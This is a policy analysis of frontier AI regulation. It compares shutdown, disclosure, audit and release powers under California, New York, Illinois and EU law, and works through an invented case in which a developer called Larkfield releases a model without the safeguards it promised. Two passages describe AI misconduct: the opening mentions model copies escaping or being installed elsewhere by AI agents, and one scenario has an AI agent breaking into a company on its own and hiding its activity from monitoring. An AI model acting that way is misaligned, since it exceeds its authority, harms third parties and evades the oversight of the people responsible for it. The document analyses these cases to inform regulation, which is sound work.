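A shutdown order is also limited by which copies of the model the developer can stop. The developer can stop copies on its own servers and cancel its customers' access, but it may have no way to stop a stolen copy, or one that an AI agent has installed on somebody else's computer. Verifiers could run a drill to test the shutdown of copies the developer controls, but a successful drill would not show that it could find an escaped copy.

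#### A cap on self-improvement

If a company kept a model entirely in-house and used it to build a more powerful one, neither a ban on unsafe release nor a withdrawal order would clearly apply. The proposed cap could make some of that work unlawful before the new model was finished.

The cap's effect would depend heavily on how recursive self-improvement is defined. If it means only that a model designs its successor "without human input", a company could stay outside the cap by keeping a few researchers involved. Lost Coast Outpost describes the proposal more broadly, as government limits on using AI to design AI, which could affect ordinary work at the leading laboratories. Anthropic, for instance, reported that its models led more than a quarter of its AI research and development in August. The recommendations would also make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate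 AI development, which would give officials one measure of that automation.

It is also unclear whether the state would have to act before the limit applied. Newsom's office describes a "power to cap", which would have no effect until an official used it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, referred to a ban, which would apply from the day the law took effect. The legislature will have to choose between the two when it writes a bill.

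#### Reactions and next steps

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He takes office in January, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. As of early December, the plan does not give anyone the power to shut down a model.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) collects responses from safety groups. Bullock called the report "excellent", and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project urged Newsom and the legislature to act immediately. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, asked Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. The governor's office had gathered these comments for publicity, so their unanimity is not good evidence of wider opinion. Among developers, Anthropic said it was encouraged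 that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation.

Congress could still override part of the plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from adding substantive duties for AI developers on three subjects, which Broadband Breakfast lists as openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. Shutdown orders are not among them, so California's might survive the bill, but without new incident reports and audits, state officials would often not know when to issue one. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed on 19 November to keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, but she had not published revised text a week later. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

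## One risky release under each law

The following case is invented. Larkfield, an AI developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, spent $500 million on computing to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations. Under Larkfield's framework, a model crosses the cyber-risk threshold if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Larkfield promises that before it releases such a model, it will set up identity checks for customers who want to use the model for security work, and live monitoring that cuts off attacks.

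On 25 January 2028 the model crosses the threshold in tests. Larkfield releases it on 1 March with the monitoring unfinished. Larkfield states in its transparency report that both safeguards are complete, and the executive who approves the report knows this is false. On 11 March a criminal gang uses the model to break into a payroll company with offices in New York and Dublin. The gang directs each step, and the model finds the weak points and writes the attack code. The gang steals two million people's records and causes $40 million in damage, but nobody is hurt.

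In this hypothetical, Larkfield operates in all three states, sells the model in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The laws of early December 2026 still apply, and SB 1047 is treated as if it had become law in 2024.

### A month before release

On 1 February no state official knows about the test. Anyone can read Larkfield's framework online, but officials' only other routine source is the confidential summary of risks from internal use. If Larkfield sent one in early January, the next is due in early April, after both the release and the intrusion. Larkfield might also leave the test out of that summary, because it ran the test to prepare for a launch.

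An engineer could warn the Attorney General. SB 53 protects safety staff who report that a developer "has violated" the Act, but Larkfield has not violated anything yet, so the engineer would have to rely on the separate protection for reports of catastrophic danger. The Illinois General Assembly gave safety staff similar protection. It also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith, but that amendment would not help an engineer who reports before the violation happens.

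Even with the engineer's warning, California's Attorney General still could not seek a penalty under SB 53. He could try using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a company that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. Releasing the model without the promised monitoring would be unlawful because SB 53 requires Larkfield to follow its own framework. The consumer laws of New York and Illinois also cover deception a company is about to commit, but a judge applying them would be more likely to order Larkfield to correct the false report than to delay the launch.

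The AI Office knows more. Article 52 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold, so Larkfield probably gave notice during training. The Office also has the unredacted framework. It lacks the test results, but it can ask whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the monitoring works. If Larkfield admitted the problem, the Office could invite it to make a binding commitment to finish the monitoring before launch. It is less clear whether the Office could forbid the launch.

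Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have read Larkfield's unredacted safety protocol and its latest audit report, but both would probably have predated the test. The bill required developers to keep detailed test records but gave him no right to see them on request. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also protected employees, and contractors who worked on risk, if they reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The engineer could therefore have given an early warning more safely, and the Attorney General could have brought a case based on it.

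### Release day

On 1 March Larkfield violates its framework. A statement such as "every safeguard our framework requires is in place" probably also violates two bans on false statements, one about managing catastrophic risk and one about complying with the framework. The good-faith exception does not protect Larkfield, because the executive knew the statement was false.

If courts count three violations, Larkfield could owe up to $3 million in California and $7 million in each of New York and Illinois ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two). The total would be $17 million, which Larkfield earns in about seven and a half hours.

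All three attorneys general could sue that afternoon if they knew the monitoring did not exist, but they could not learn this from the report. None of the three acts lets an official take the model offline. Illinois's audit duty began two months earlier, but Larkfield could hire its auditor late in the year. The audit has to cover false statements, so a competent auditor should notice that the monitoring did not exist in March, though the audit report might not arrive until 2029.

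In Europe, Larkfield sends the AI Office its model report by release day and repeats the false claim in it. The missing monitoring probably also breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risk, regardless of what Larkfield promised. The Office can evaluate the model to investigate that risk without first asking for documents. An evaluator who spent a few days sending the model hacking requests through an ordinary customer account would probably notice that nothing cut them off.

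SB 1047 would have made the release itself unlawful if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have had a good case, since Larkfield's own tests showed that the model could break into defended networks and the main safeguard was missing. Larkfield could have replied that the bill's cyber category covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, and that a payroll company is not critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could have asked for an injunction at once, but he would have needed a tip, because Larkfield's signed compliance statement was not due until 31 March.

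### After the intrusion

Larkfield does not have to report the intrusion to California. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the California Legislature defined each of them too narrowly for this case:

- *Access to the model's weights.* The gang used an ordinary account and never touched the weights, and this category also requires death or injury.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The damage is $40 million, far below the $1 billion threshold.
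- *Loss of control.* People directed the model throughout, and nobody was hurt.
- *Deception of the developer.* The model did what its users asked and hid nothing from Larkfield.

The second category has another obstacle besides the amount of damage. The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", and it counts expert-level help to people only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the same gang had caused $5 billion in damage while directing every step, Larkfield could still argue that it had nothing to report.

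New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their 72-hour deadlines never start. The state agencies may learn about the intrusion from the news. An attorney general could then subpoena Larkfield's emails, discover the unfinished monitoring and sue over the events of 1 March. The state would not have to prove that the missing safeguard caused the intrusion. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. Blaming the gang might persuade a judge to set a lower penalty, but it would not excuse the false report.

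Larkfield has to report the incident to the AI Office. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and the theft of Irish workers' records could involve both. The Code of Practice explicitly covers cyberattacks and gives Larkfield five days to report.

The Commission can then evaluate the model and, if it finds a serious concern, request that Larkfield finish the monitoring. It can restrict sales to only those customers whose identity Larkfield has checked, or withdraw the model, and it can fine Larkfield up to $600 million.

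SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. It defined a safety incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", so nobody had to be hurt. The intrusion could also have led to a fine, because theft and property damage were enough for one even when they fell far short of a critical harm. The maximum for a first violation would have been 10% of the computing cost, or $50 million. The state would have had to show that Larkfield's violation caused the harm, which the three enacted laws don't require, and Larkfield would have argued that the gang could have succeeded anyway.

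### The report is truthful

If Larkfield's report admits that the monitoring is unfinished, the penalties for false statements no longer apply in any of the three states. That leaves one violation in each state, for breaking the framework, and the maximum total penalty falls from $17 million to $3 million.

But anyone can now read the admission on release day. If Larkfield expected to pay the full $3 million for telling the truth, and the full $17 million only if somebody exposed the lie, lying would be cheaper whenever the chance of exposure was below about 18%. Fraud claims and lost customers would add to the cost of lying, but the penalties alone give companies little reason to be honest.

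If the company is honest, the European Commission cannot fine it for misleading information but keeps its other powers. The Commission also learns about the missing monitoring ten days before the intrusion, which might be enough time to issue an urgent order. SB 1047's ban on unsafe release would have applied in the same way whether or not the company was honest.

### The framework never promised safeguards

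Suppose the report is false again, but the framework doesn't cover monitoring or identity checks. Larkfield has still made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, so each state can seek up to $1 million, even though Larkfield has not broken its framework or lied about complying with it.

If Larkfield had made no promises and told the truth, it would face almost no state penalties. An attorney general could still argue that a framework with no cyber safeguards was not a "compliant document", but otherwise Larkfield could release the same model, still without the monitoring, and not break any of the three state acts.

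Larkfield could try to reach that position at the last minute by deleting the promise on 29 February and releasing the model the next day. The state laws allow 30 days to publish the new framework and its justification, so Larkfield could wait until 30 March, after the gang had struck. But a court might well hold Larkfield to the published version until it posted the new one, since the laws require a company to publish its framework as well as comply with it.

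The missing promise matters much less in Europe, because the Act itself imposes the duty to mitigate systemic risk. Larkfield would also have been at legal risk under SB 1047, which required a protocol with protections good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care. Leaving those protections out of the protocol would itself have been a violation.

### The model stays inside the company

In the last variation, Larkfield never releases the model. Its engineers use it to write software, and on 11 March one of their AI agents breaks into the payroll company on its own. Larkfield makes its false claim about the safeguards in a confidential summary to the state agencies.

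Under the state laws, Larkfield does not need a transparency report for an internal model. It has not broken its framework either, since it promised only to have the safeguards in place before release. The false statement still violates these laws, because their ban on false statements also covers confidential filings.

Larkfield is more likely to have to report this intrusion than the one by the gang. If the agent hid its activity from Larkfield's monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the incident would fit the fourth category even if no one was injured. If the agent hid nothing, the damage would again be too small to require a report.

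The EU's powers become much less certain. The European Commission says the rules for general-purpose models apply to developers that place such models on the market. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that Larkfield fails both conditions, because the model writes code for products that Larkfield sells and the agent stole workers' personal data.

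SB 1047 would have lost the least coverage because its ban also applied to internal use. None of its exceptions would have covered writing commercial software.

### The powers compared

In the table, "court" means officials need a judge's order. "Present" means they can act without one, even if the developer can challenge them afterwards. "Absent" with no number after it means the law has no clause on the subject. An asterisk marks a cell that lawyers could disagree about. The table leaves out subpoenas and other general investigative powers.

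| Power | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, amended | Illinois | EU AI Act | SB 1047, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive an account of risks | Present, 22757.12 | Present, 1421–1422 | Present, 10 | Present, 53 and 55 | Present, 22603(a), (f) |
| Receive a report of the gang's intrusion | Absent, 22757.11(d) | Absent, 1420(4) | Absent, 5 | Present, 55* | Present, 22603(g)* |
| Demand more information | Absent | Absent, unless added by rule, 1429* | Absent, except the redacted audit report, 10(d) | Present, 91 | Present for the protocol and audit report, 22603(a), (e) |
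| Test the model | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present, 92 | Absent |
| Penalise a false statement | Court, 22757.15 | Court, 1427 | Court, 25 | Present, 101(1)(b)* | Court, 22606–22607* |
| Penalise a broken framework | Court, 22757.15* | Court, 1427* | Court, 25* | Absent | Court, 22603(a), 22606 |
| Penalise weak safeguards that nobody promised | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present, 55 and 101(1)(a) | Court, 22603, 22606 |
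| Require a correction | Court, through other laws, section 5(c)* | Court, through other laws, 1424* | Court, through other laws, 30* | Present, 93(1)(b) | Court, 22606(a)(4) |
| Approve the model before release | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Block a planned release | Court, through other laws, section 5(c)* | Absent | Absent | Present, 93(1)(c)* | Court, 22606(a)(4)* |
| Withdraw the model | Court, through other laws, section 5(c)* | Court, through other laws, 1424* | Court, through other laws, 30* | Present, 93(1)(c) | Court, 22606(a)(4) |

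**Reporting the intrusion.** The EU's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 deals with models, so a company outside the Code could dispute how the definition applies. Under SB 1047, the intrusion best fit the category "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". Larkfield could argue that its monitoring did not fail because it was never finished. I doubt a court would accept that argument, because it would excuse the companies with the weakest controls.

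New York's new office could probably use its rulemaking power to require reports on intrusions like this one, because the act gives only examples of the extra reports the office may demand. A developer might object that such a rule would undo the legislature's narrow definition.

**Penalising false statements.** Article 101, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, allows a fine if a developer fails to comply with a request for information "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Larkfield volunteered its model report under the Code, so it could argue that this provision covers only answers to formal requests. The Commission could avoid this dispute by formally requesting the same information. SB 1047 banned false statements about a safety protocol only if they already broke another state law, and it is doubtful whether the Attorney General could have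 sought a fine for one that caused no harm.

**Penalising a broken framework.** The three state laws define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. Larkfield could argue that its promise of identity checks was not legally part of the framework, because the checks were meant to stop human hackers, whose attacks fall outside that definition. The state has the stronger argument in this case, because the threshold that triggered the promise measured what the model could do without human help.

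**Corrections and withdrawal in the states.** To seek a correction or withdrawal, an attorney general would need an older law. In New York, that would probably be section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated illegality. Larkfield could point out that the legislature can expressly link a business statute to that section, as it did in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 863*. The amended RAISE Act contains no such link. The Attorney General could reply that the act preserves existing remedies, and that section 63(12) treats conduct affecting more than one person as "repeated". A false report to thousands of customers could therefore qualify even if Larkfield published it only once. In all three states, an order to correct the report would be easier to get than an order to withdraw the model.

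**Blocking the release.** California's Attorney General could rely on the words "proposes to engage", but no court has decided whether those words can be used to hold a developer to its own safety framework before a launch. SB 1047 allowed a lawsuit "for a violation", so Larkfield could have argued that the state had to wait for the release. But courts often stop threatened violations, and the bill's broad list of remedies would have supported allowing an earlier suit. In the EU, lawyers could disagree about whether the Commission can restrict a model before its release, though an announced launch date would help the Commission's case.

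## The argument over how much power to give regulators

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are mostly limited to disclosure and penalties. The governors of California and New York gave reasons for this, but those reasons only partly explain the outcome.

### Why the state laws stop where they do

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he supported regulating AI companies. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors". His main objection was that the bill selected models by computing power and cost. He argued that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous yet escape the bill, which might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill held large models to strict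 standards even for their most basic uses. He wrote that regulation should follow from evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are changing.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, but it doesn't resolve his objection about size. It keeps the computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so it still doesn't cover a small dangerous model. Newsom could reply that covering the wrong models does less damage when developers must publish a document than when they must withhold a product. But a better-targeted release ban would also have met his objection, and nothing in his veto message rules one out.

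After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is guided by the principle of "trust but verify", under which the state lets companies manage their own risks but checks their claims. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, the group wanted rules "commensurate with the associated risk" that would not hold back innovation. It endorsed no particular bill. It warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient", citing how the tobacco industry distorted public understanding of smoking, and called for independent verification.

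The legislature followed the group's advice on trusting developers more fully than its advice on verification. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have required developers to use outside assessors, as the group had recommended. CSIS notes that the final text made outside assessment optional. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) attributes the result to politics, arguing that California had rejected stronger terms and that SB 53 was what it would accept.

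Governor Hochul gave a different reason for weakening New York's RAISE Act. She wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She said the agreed changes would make developers publish frameworks with "standardized criteria" and report incidents within 72 hours.

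The new text is more specific about what a company must write down, but it removed the requirement on how safe a model has to be. New York could have kept the release ban and asked a regulator to publish guidance on "unreasonable risk", as SB 1047 would have done in California. According to City & State (2025), Hochul opened the negotiations with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, a law that California had changed significantly at the urging of AI developers. Berman and Oberfield also describe heavy lobbying by technology companies in New York, though the companies failed to get the reporting deadline extended to 15 days.

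CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that passed mostly require what leading developers already do. It suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards California's version after California settled on one that companies could accept. In 2023 OpenAI openly favoured licences for powerful models. By 2026, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, it was backing the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism".

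This pattern is good evidence of what legislatures will pass but weak evidence of which powers would work, since nobody has tried the rejected ones. Illinois is a partial exception. Its audit duty goes beyond what California and New York require, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Industry support may therefore depend on the kind of power as well as its strength. Companies can choose their auditor in Illinois, which they could not do with an official who had power over releases.

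### The case for stopping at disclosure

Some critics think even disclosure laws go too far. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, lists frontier safety laws among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy and gives the RAISE Act as its example. More often, opponents of stronger powers accept disclosure laws but argue that legislators should require nothing more, at least for now.

Opponents of giving regulators more power argue first that regulators know too little to judge whether a model is safe. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, makes this case in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. For now, he opposes standards for AI systems built by other AI systems because he doubts that policymakers could design any of them well, not because he thinks the subject is unimportant. He expects more advanced AI to improve both the available tests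 and people's understanding of what the rules should achieve, so a standard written early would probably be poor.

Bullock (2026) gives the best answer to this in *Congress Should Do Something*. Agencies take years to build expertise, and he argues that the federal government should start now because AI could pose extremely serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If the government waits until it understands AI, it may still have no staff who do. Ball's supporters could reply that the agency's inexperience would hurt the companies it regulated while it learned.

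Bullock himself accepts much of the premise for states. He thinks Illinois designed its audit law well but lacks the capacity to run a complex technical programme for companies based elsewhere. Regulators' ignorance is therefore a stronger argument against a state licensing office than against a federal one. It is also a weak argument against powers that need little scientific judgement, such as checking whether a company ran the ten tests it promised.

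The next premise is that disclosure will produce the evidence regulators lack. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies reveal how they manage risks, so that later laws can draw on experience. The report is partly a defence of an approach that Cuéllar, who helped write it, had already recommended as co-leader of California's 2025 working group.

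Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the companies control the evidence. SB 53 has no routine way to verify what they publish, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Companies can also comply while disclosing very little. Bullock argues, for example, that xAI complied by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms.

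The Carnegie writers would reply that their approach includes verification by government bodies, and they want California to develop more capacity for testing and assessment. But that verification would require inspection powers that SB 53 does not give to any agency. Disclosure has still produced some useful evidence, such as OpenAI's missing risk tiers, though disclosed documents are better evidence of whether a company keeps its promises than of whether its models are safe.

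Opponents of stronger powers also warn that an official who wrongly blocks a model denies people its benefits, and that those people may never learn what they missed. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that governments should use existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence. This would preserve the "option value" of waiting, which is the benefit of delaying a hard-to-reverse decision until better information arrives.

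Whether this argument works depends heavily on how much damage a disaster could do. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a safety review delays a model by a month and the delay costs society $300 million. The review is worth having if the reduction in the probability of disaster, multiplied by the damage, exceeds $300 million. For a $1 billion disaster, the review would have to cut the probability by more than 30 percentage points, which is implausible for nearly any model. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of just over 0.3 points would be enough. People who disagree about approval powers often disagree about how bad the worst case could be, and disclosure has so far done little to settle that.

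Option value can also be a reason to give regulators more power. A company can release a delayed model later, but it cannot take back published weights, and nobody can reverse a mass-casualty attack. Defenders of disclosure can answer that rules are hard to reverse too, because agencies rarely give up powers they have gained. That seems right, but it is a better argument for powers that expire or need renewal than for giving regulators no such powers.

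### The case for stronger powers

Supporters of stronger powers point out that developers write their own standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 does not stop a company from announcing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired the EU Code's working group on risk mitigation, says companies should not "grade their own homework". An August 2026 commentary in Fortune compares AI developers with Boeing, which does not decide alone whether its aircraft are fit to fly, and with drug companies, which do not have the final say on whether their trials justify approval.

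The best objection to giving regulators more power is that companies know far more about their models than officials do, and sometimes show restraint that no law requires. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because of its ability to find security flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Bailey (2026) adds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. He argues that mandatory disclosure at least holds companies to their own safety commitments while the technology develops.

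CSIS replies that the Mythos decision depended entirely on Anthropic's attitude, and that another company might have released the same model for commercial reasons. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, though, because aviation regulators can draw on decades of accidents and agreed engineering tests, while the people who would approve an AI model have few agreed tests. The comparison supports independent checks of a company's work, but it does not show that the checker would know when to refuse approval.

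A second complaint is that SB 53's penalties may be trivial compared with the revenue of the companies it covers, as Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) warns. The paper describes enforcement as the larger problem, because injured people cannot sue under the Act and the Attorney General has to balance AI cases against hundreds of other priorities in areas such as antitrust, civil rights and the environment.

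A defender of the present laws could accept all this and propose larger fines. A draft federal bill from June, for example, has penalties of up to $1 million a day. Larger fines would answer much of the complaint without letting anyone block a model. But they would not help if a prosecutor never discovered the violation, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer worth $50 billion that risks causing $500 billion in damage has a financial reason to worry about only the first $50 billion. Economists call this the judgement-proof problem, and it is one reason governments inspect dangerous factories before an accident as well as suing their owners afterwards.

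The strongest argument for giving regulators more power is that a later fine cannot undo some harms. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly". Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 includes no emergency power and places no general duty on companies to reduce a catastrophic risk, even after they have found one in a model people are using.

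But a power to act early helps only if officials can recognise the danger early. If tests of a new model are inconclusive, a regulator may approve it, and the public may trust it more than the evidence justifies. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies here too. Aalok Mehta of CSIS argues that approval before release "can only be part of the story", since governments also need to monitor models and respond to incidents afterwards. Supporters of stronger powers can accept this, because withdrawal orders and emergency shutdowns let regulators respond to evidence that appears after release.

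#### Powers without clear limits

Officials could also misuse a power to block models. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's ability to punish AI companies already has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected speech. A president who could keep a model off the market might use that power against a company whose chatbot gave answers he disliked.

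The federal government has already shown how such a power might work. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Bullock says that in practice this forced Anthropic to revoke all public access. According to Zimmermann, the government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. Bullock takes no position on whether the order was wise, but criticises the government for improvising with legal authority that Congress did not design for AI and for giving the company no due process.

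The Fable order supports Londoño's fear of unchecked power, but it also suggests that refusing to write a law does not keep the government from acting. A statute could at least specify what evidence officials need, how long an order lasts and how quickly a court must review it. The order also doesn't fit the view that the United States is choosing between a disclosure system and an approval system, because for a few weeks a company was not free to release its model even though the country had no proper approval law.

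### Is disclosure a first stage?

Many people in this debate hold a view between the two camps. Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". The Carnegie writers call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say it should not be the last. Bullock thinks all three state laws were always meant as a foundation. Even Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

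On this view, a state should first require companies to explain themselves, then learn from what they report, and then give officials whatever powers the evidence justifies. California is a partial test of this approach because it has moved from SB 53 to much stronger proposals in just over a year.

Disclosure duties began in January 2026 and the state recommended stronger powers in November, a sequence that fits the theory well. The reason for the recommendations fits less well, because pressure for stronger rules grew after the Hugging Face attack. Companies' confidential filings may also have influenced the recommendations, but outsiders cannot tell. The public evidence suggests that California learned mainly from that highly visible failure and from the fact that SB 53's reporting duty did not cover it.

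SB 53 still made further regulation easier, because legislators can now lengthen a list of reportable incidents or shorten a deadline instead of inventing a reporting system during a crisis. Watchdogs and journalists also had a framework to compare with OpenAI's conduct. These advantages come more from having a law and an agency in place than from the evidence that disclosure was supposed to supply.

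California's two audit laws of 2026 match the staged approach more closely. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 has a state agency bring together experts and other interested groups to write standards for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. AB 1405 bars anyone not on the state's register from offering AI audits. The state is building a supply of competent auditors before it makes developers hire them. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits, which is a good reason to develop auditors first. Virginia is moving even more gradually, and has asked a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors.

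The main danger of the staged approach is that the first stage becomes permanent. The lock-in effect that CSIS describes pulled New York towards a weaker law than its legislature had passed. Illinois moved the other way by adding audits, so lock-in is only a tendency. SB 53 does little to counter it, because the yearly review it requires covers the law's definitions, and nobody has to report on whether officials need more powers. A legislature that wanted the disclosure stage to be temporary could set a date for reviewing officials' powers, or make the disclosure law expire.

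California's test is also unfinished, because the November proposals are only recommendations. In 2025 the legislature removed outside assessments from SB 53 before passing it, and it could weaken the new plan in the same way.

### The federal threat to state powers

Even if a state gives its officials more power, the federal government may stop it. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and then dropped it.

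On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order creating an AI litigation task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. Berman and Oberfield considered it an open question whether such lawsuits could succeed.

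Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that some states were increasingly regulating AI in spite of the order. Illinois signed its law in July.

A legal challenge would probably threaten the stronger powers more than it would threaten disclosure rules. The Constitution limits how heavily a state can burden trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that frontier AI is different. Farmers can build new pens for the Californian market, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate billion-dollar model for each state, so one state's training rules affect everybody. This argument would apply to a Californian limit on how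 companies train their models, but SB 53 largely avoids it because a company can publish a framework in California without training its model differently.

#### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Congress could settle the matter more directly. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the federal government would require frameworks and incident reports much like California's.

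The draft would also give federal officials powers that the states lack. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which would help prevent vague ones. A separate agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license auditors and could revoke their licences. Its budget would be $100 million a year. Bullock calls this the best federal plan so far, but notes that it is unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate. The agency could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, but might not be able to penalise it for ignoring the auditor's findings.

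How much state power would survive depends on the word "development". The draft defines it to include training a model, changing its weights, and deciding before deployment whether it meets the safety thresholds for deployment. Laws that apply to everyone would survive, and so would rules on "post-deployment activities". Applied to the powers that states have or are considering, this wording would probably have the following effects:

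| State power | Likely effect of the June draft |
|---|---|
| Frameworks, risk reports and audits | Blocked, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal versions |
| Testing during training, or a cap on self-improvement | Blocked |
| A release ban or approval power | Probably blocked, because the decision comes before deployment |
| Emergency shutdown of a released model | Probably survives |
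| Consumer protection and public nuisance law | Survives, except for claims that rest on a blocked AI law |

Trahan's office said the three frontier safety laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. Some commentators think the draft would block only those three laws and similar ones. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. A court might treat a state rule on releasing AI models the same way if a company could comply only by training its model differently.

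Supporters of preemption argue that one national rule would be clearer and that Washington has far more expertise than any state. Bullock largely agrees about expertise, but still thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written. He worries most that it would block the laws states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, just as the risks were growing. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn today's minimum standards into "a federal ceiling". For anyone who regards disclosure as a first stage, the central problem is that the draft would give federal officials some second-stage powers but stop the states from trying others.

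#### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and broad preemption now looks harder to pass. The House Democrats' AI commission had already complained that the June draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment", and Trahan has since moved towards letting states keep stricter laws.

A strong federal law is not assured either, because President Trump could veto it and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Shortly before the elections, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president were far from agreeing on the government's role, and proposed a bipartisan commission to work out the options. The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. In October it released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with several leading AI companies. Londoño (2026) describes the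 commitment as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

The state laws remain in force for now. The elections protect states more from a preemption statute than from the December 2025 order, because the Justice Department can sue them without a vote in Congress. California is therefore likely to draft its new powers with a lawsuit in mind, which favours rules on incidents and shutdown over rules on how companies train their models.
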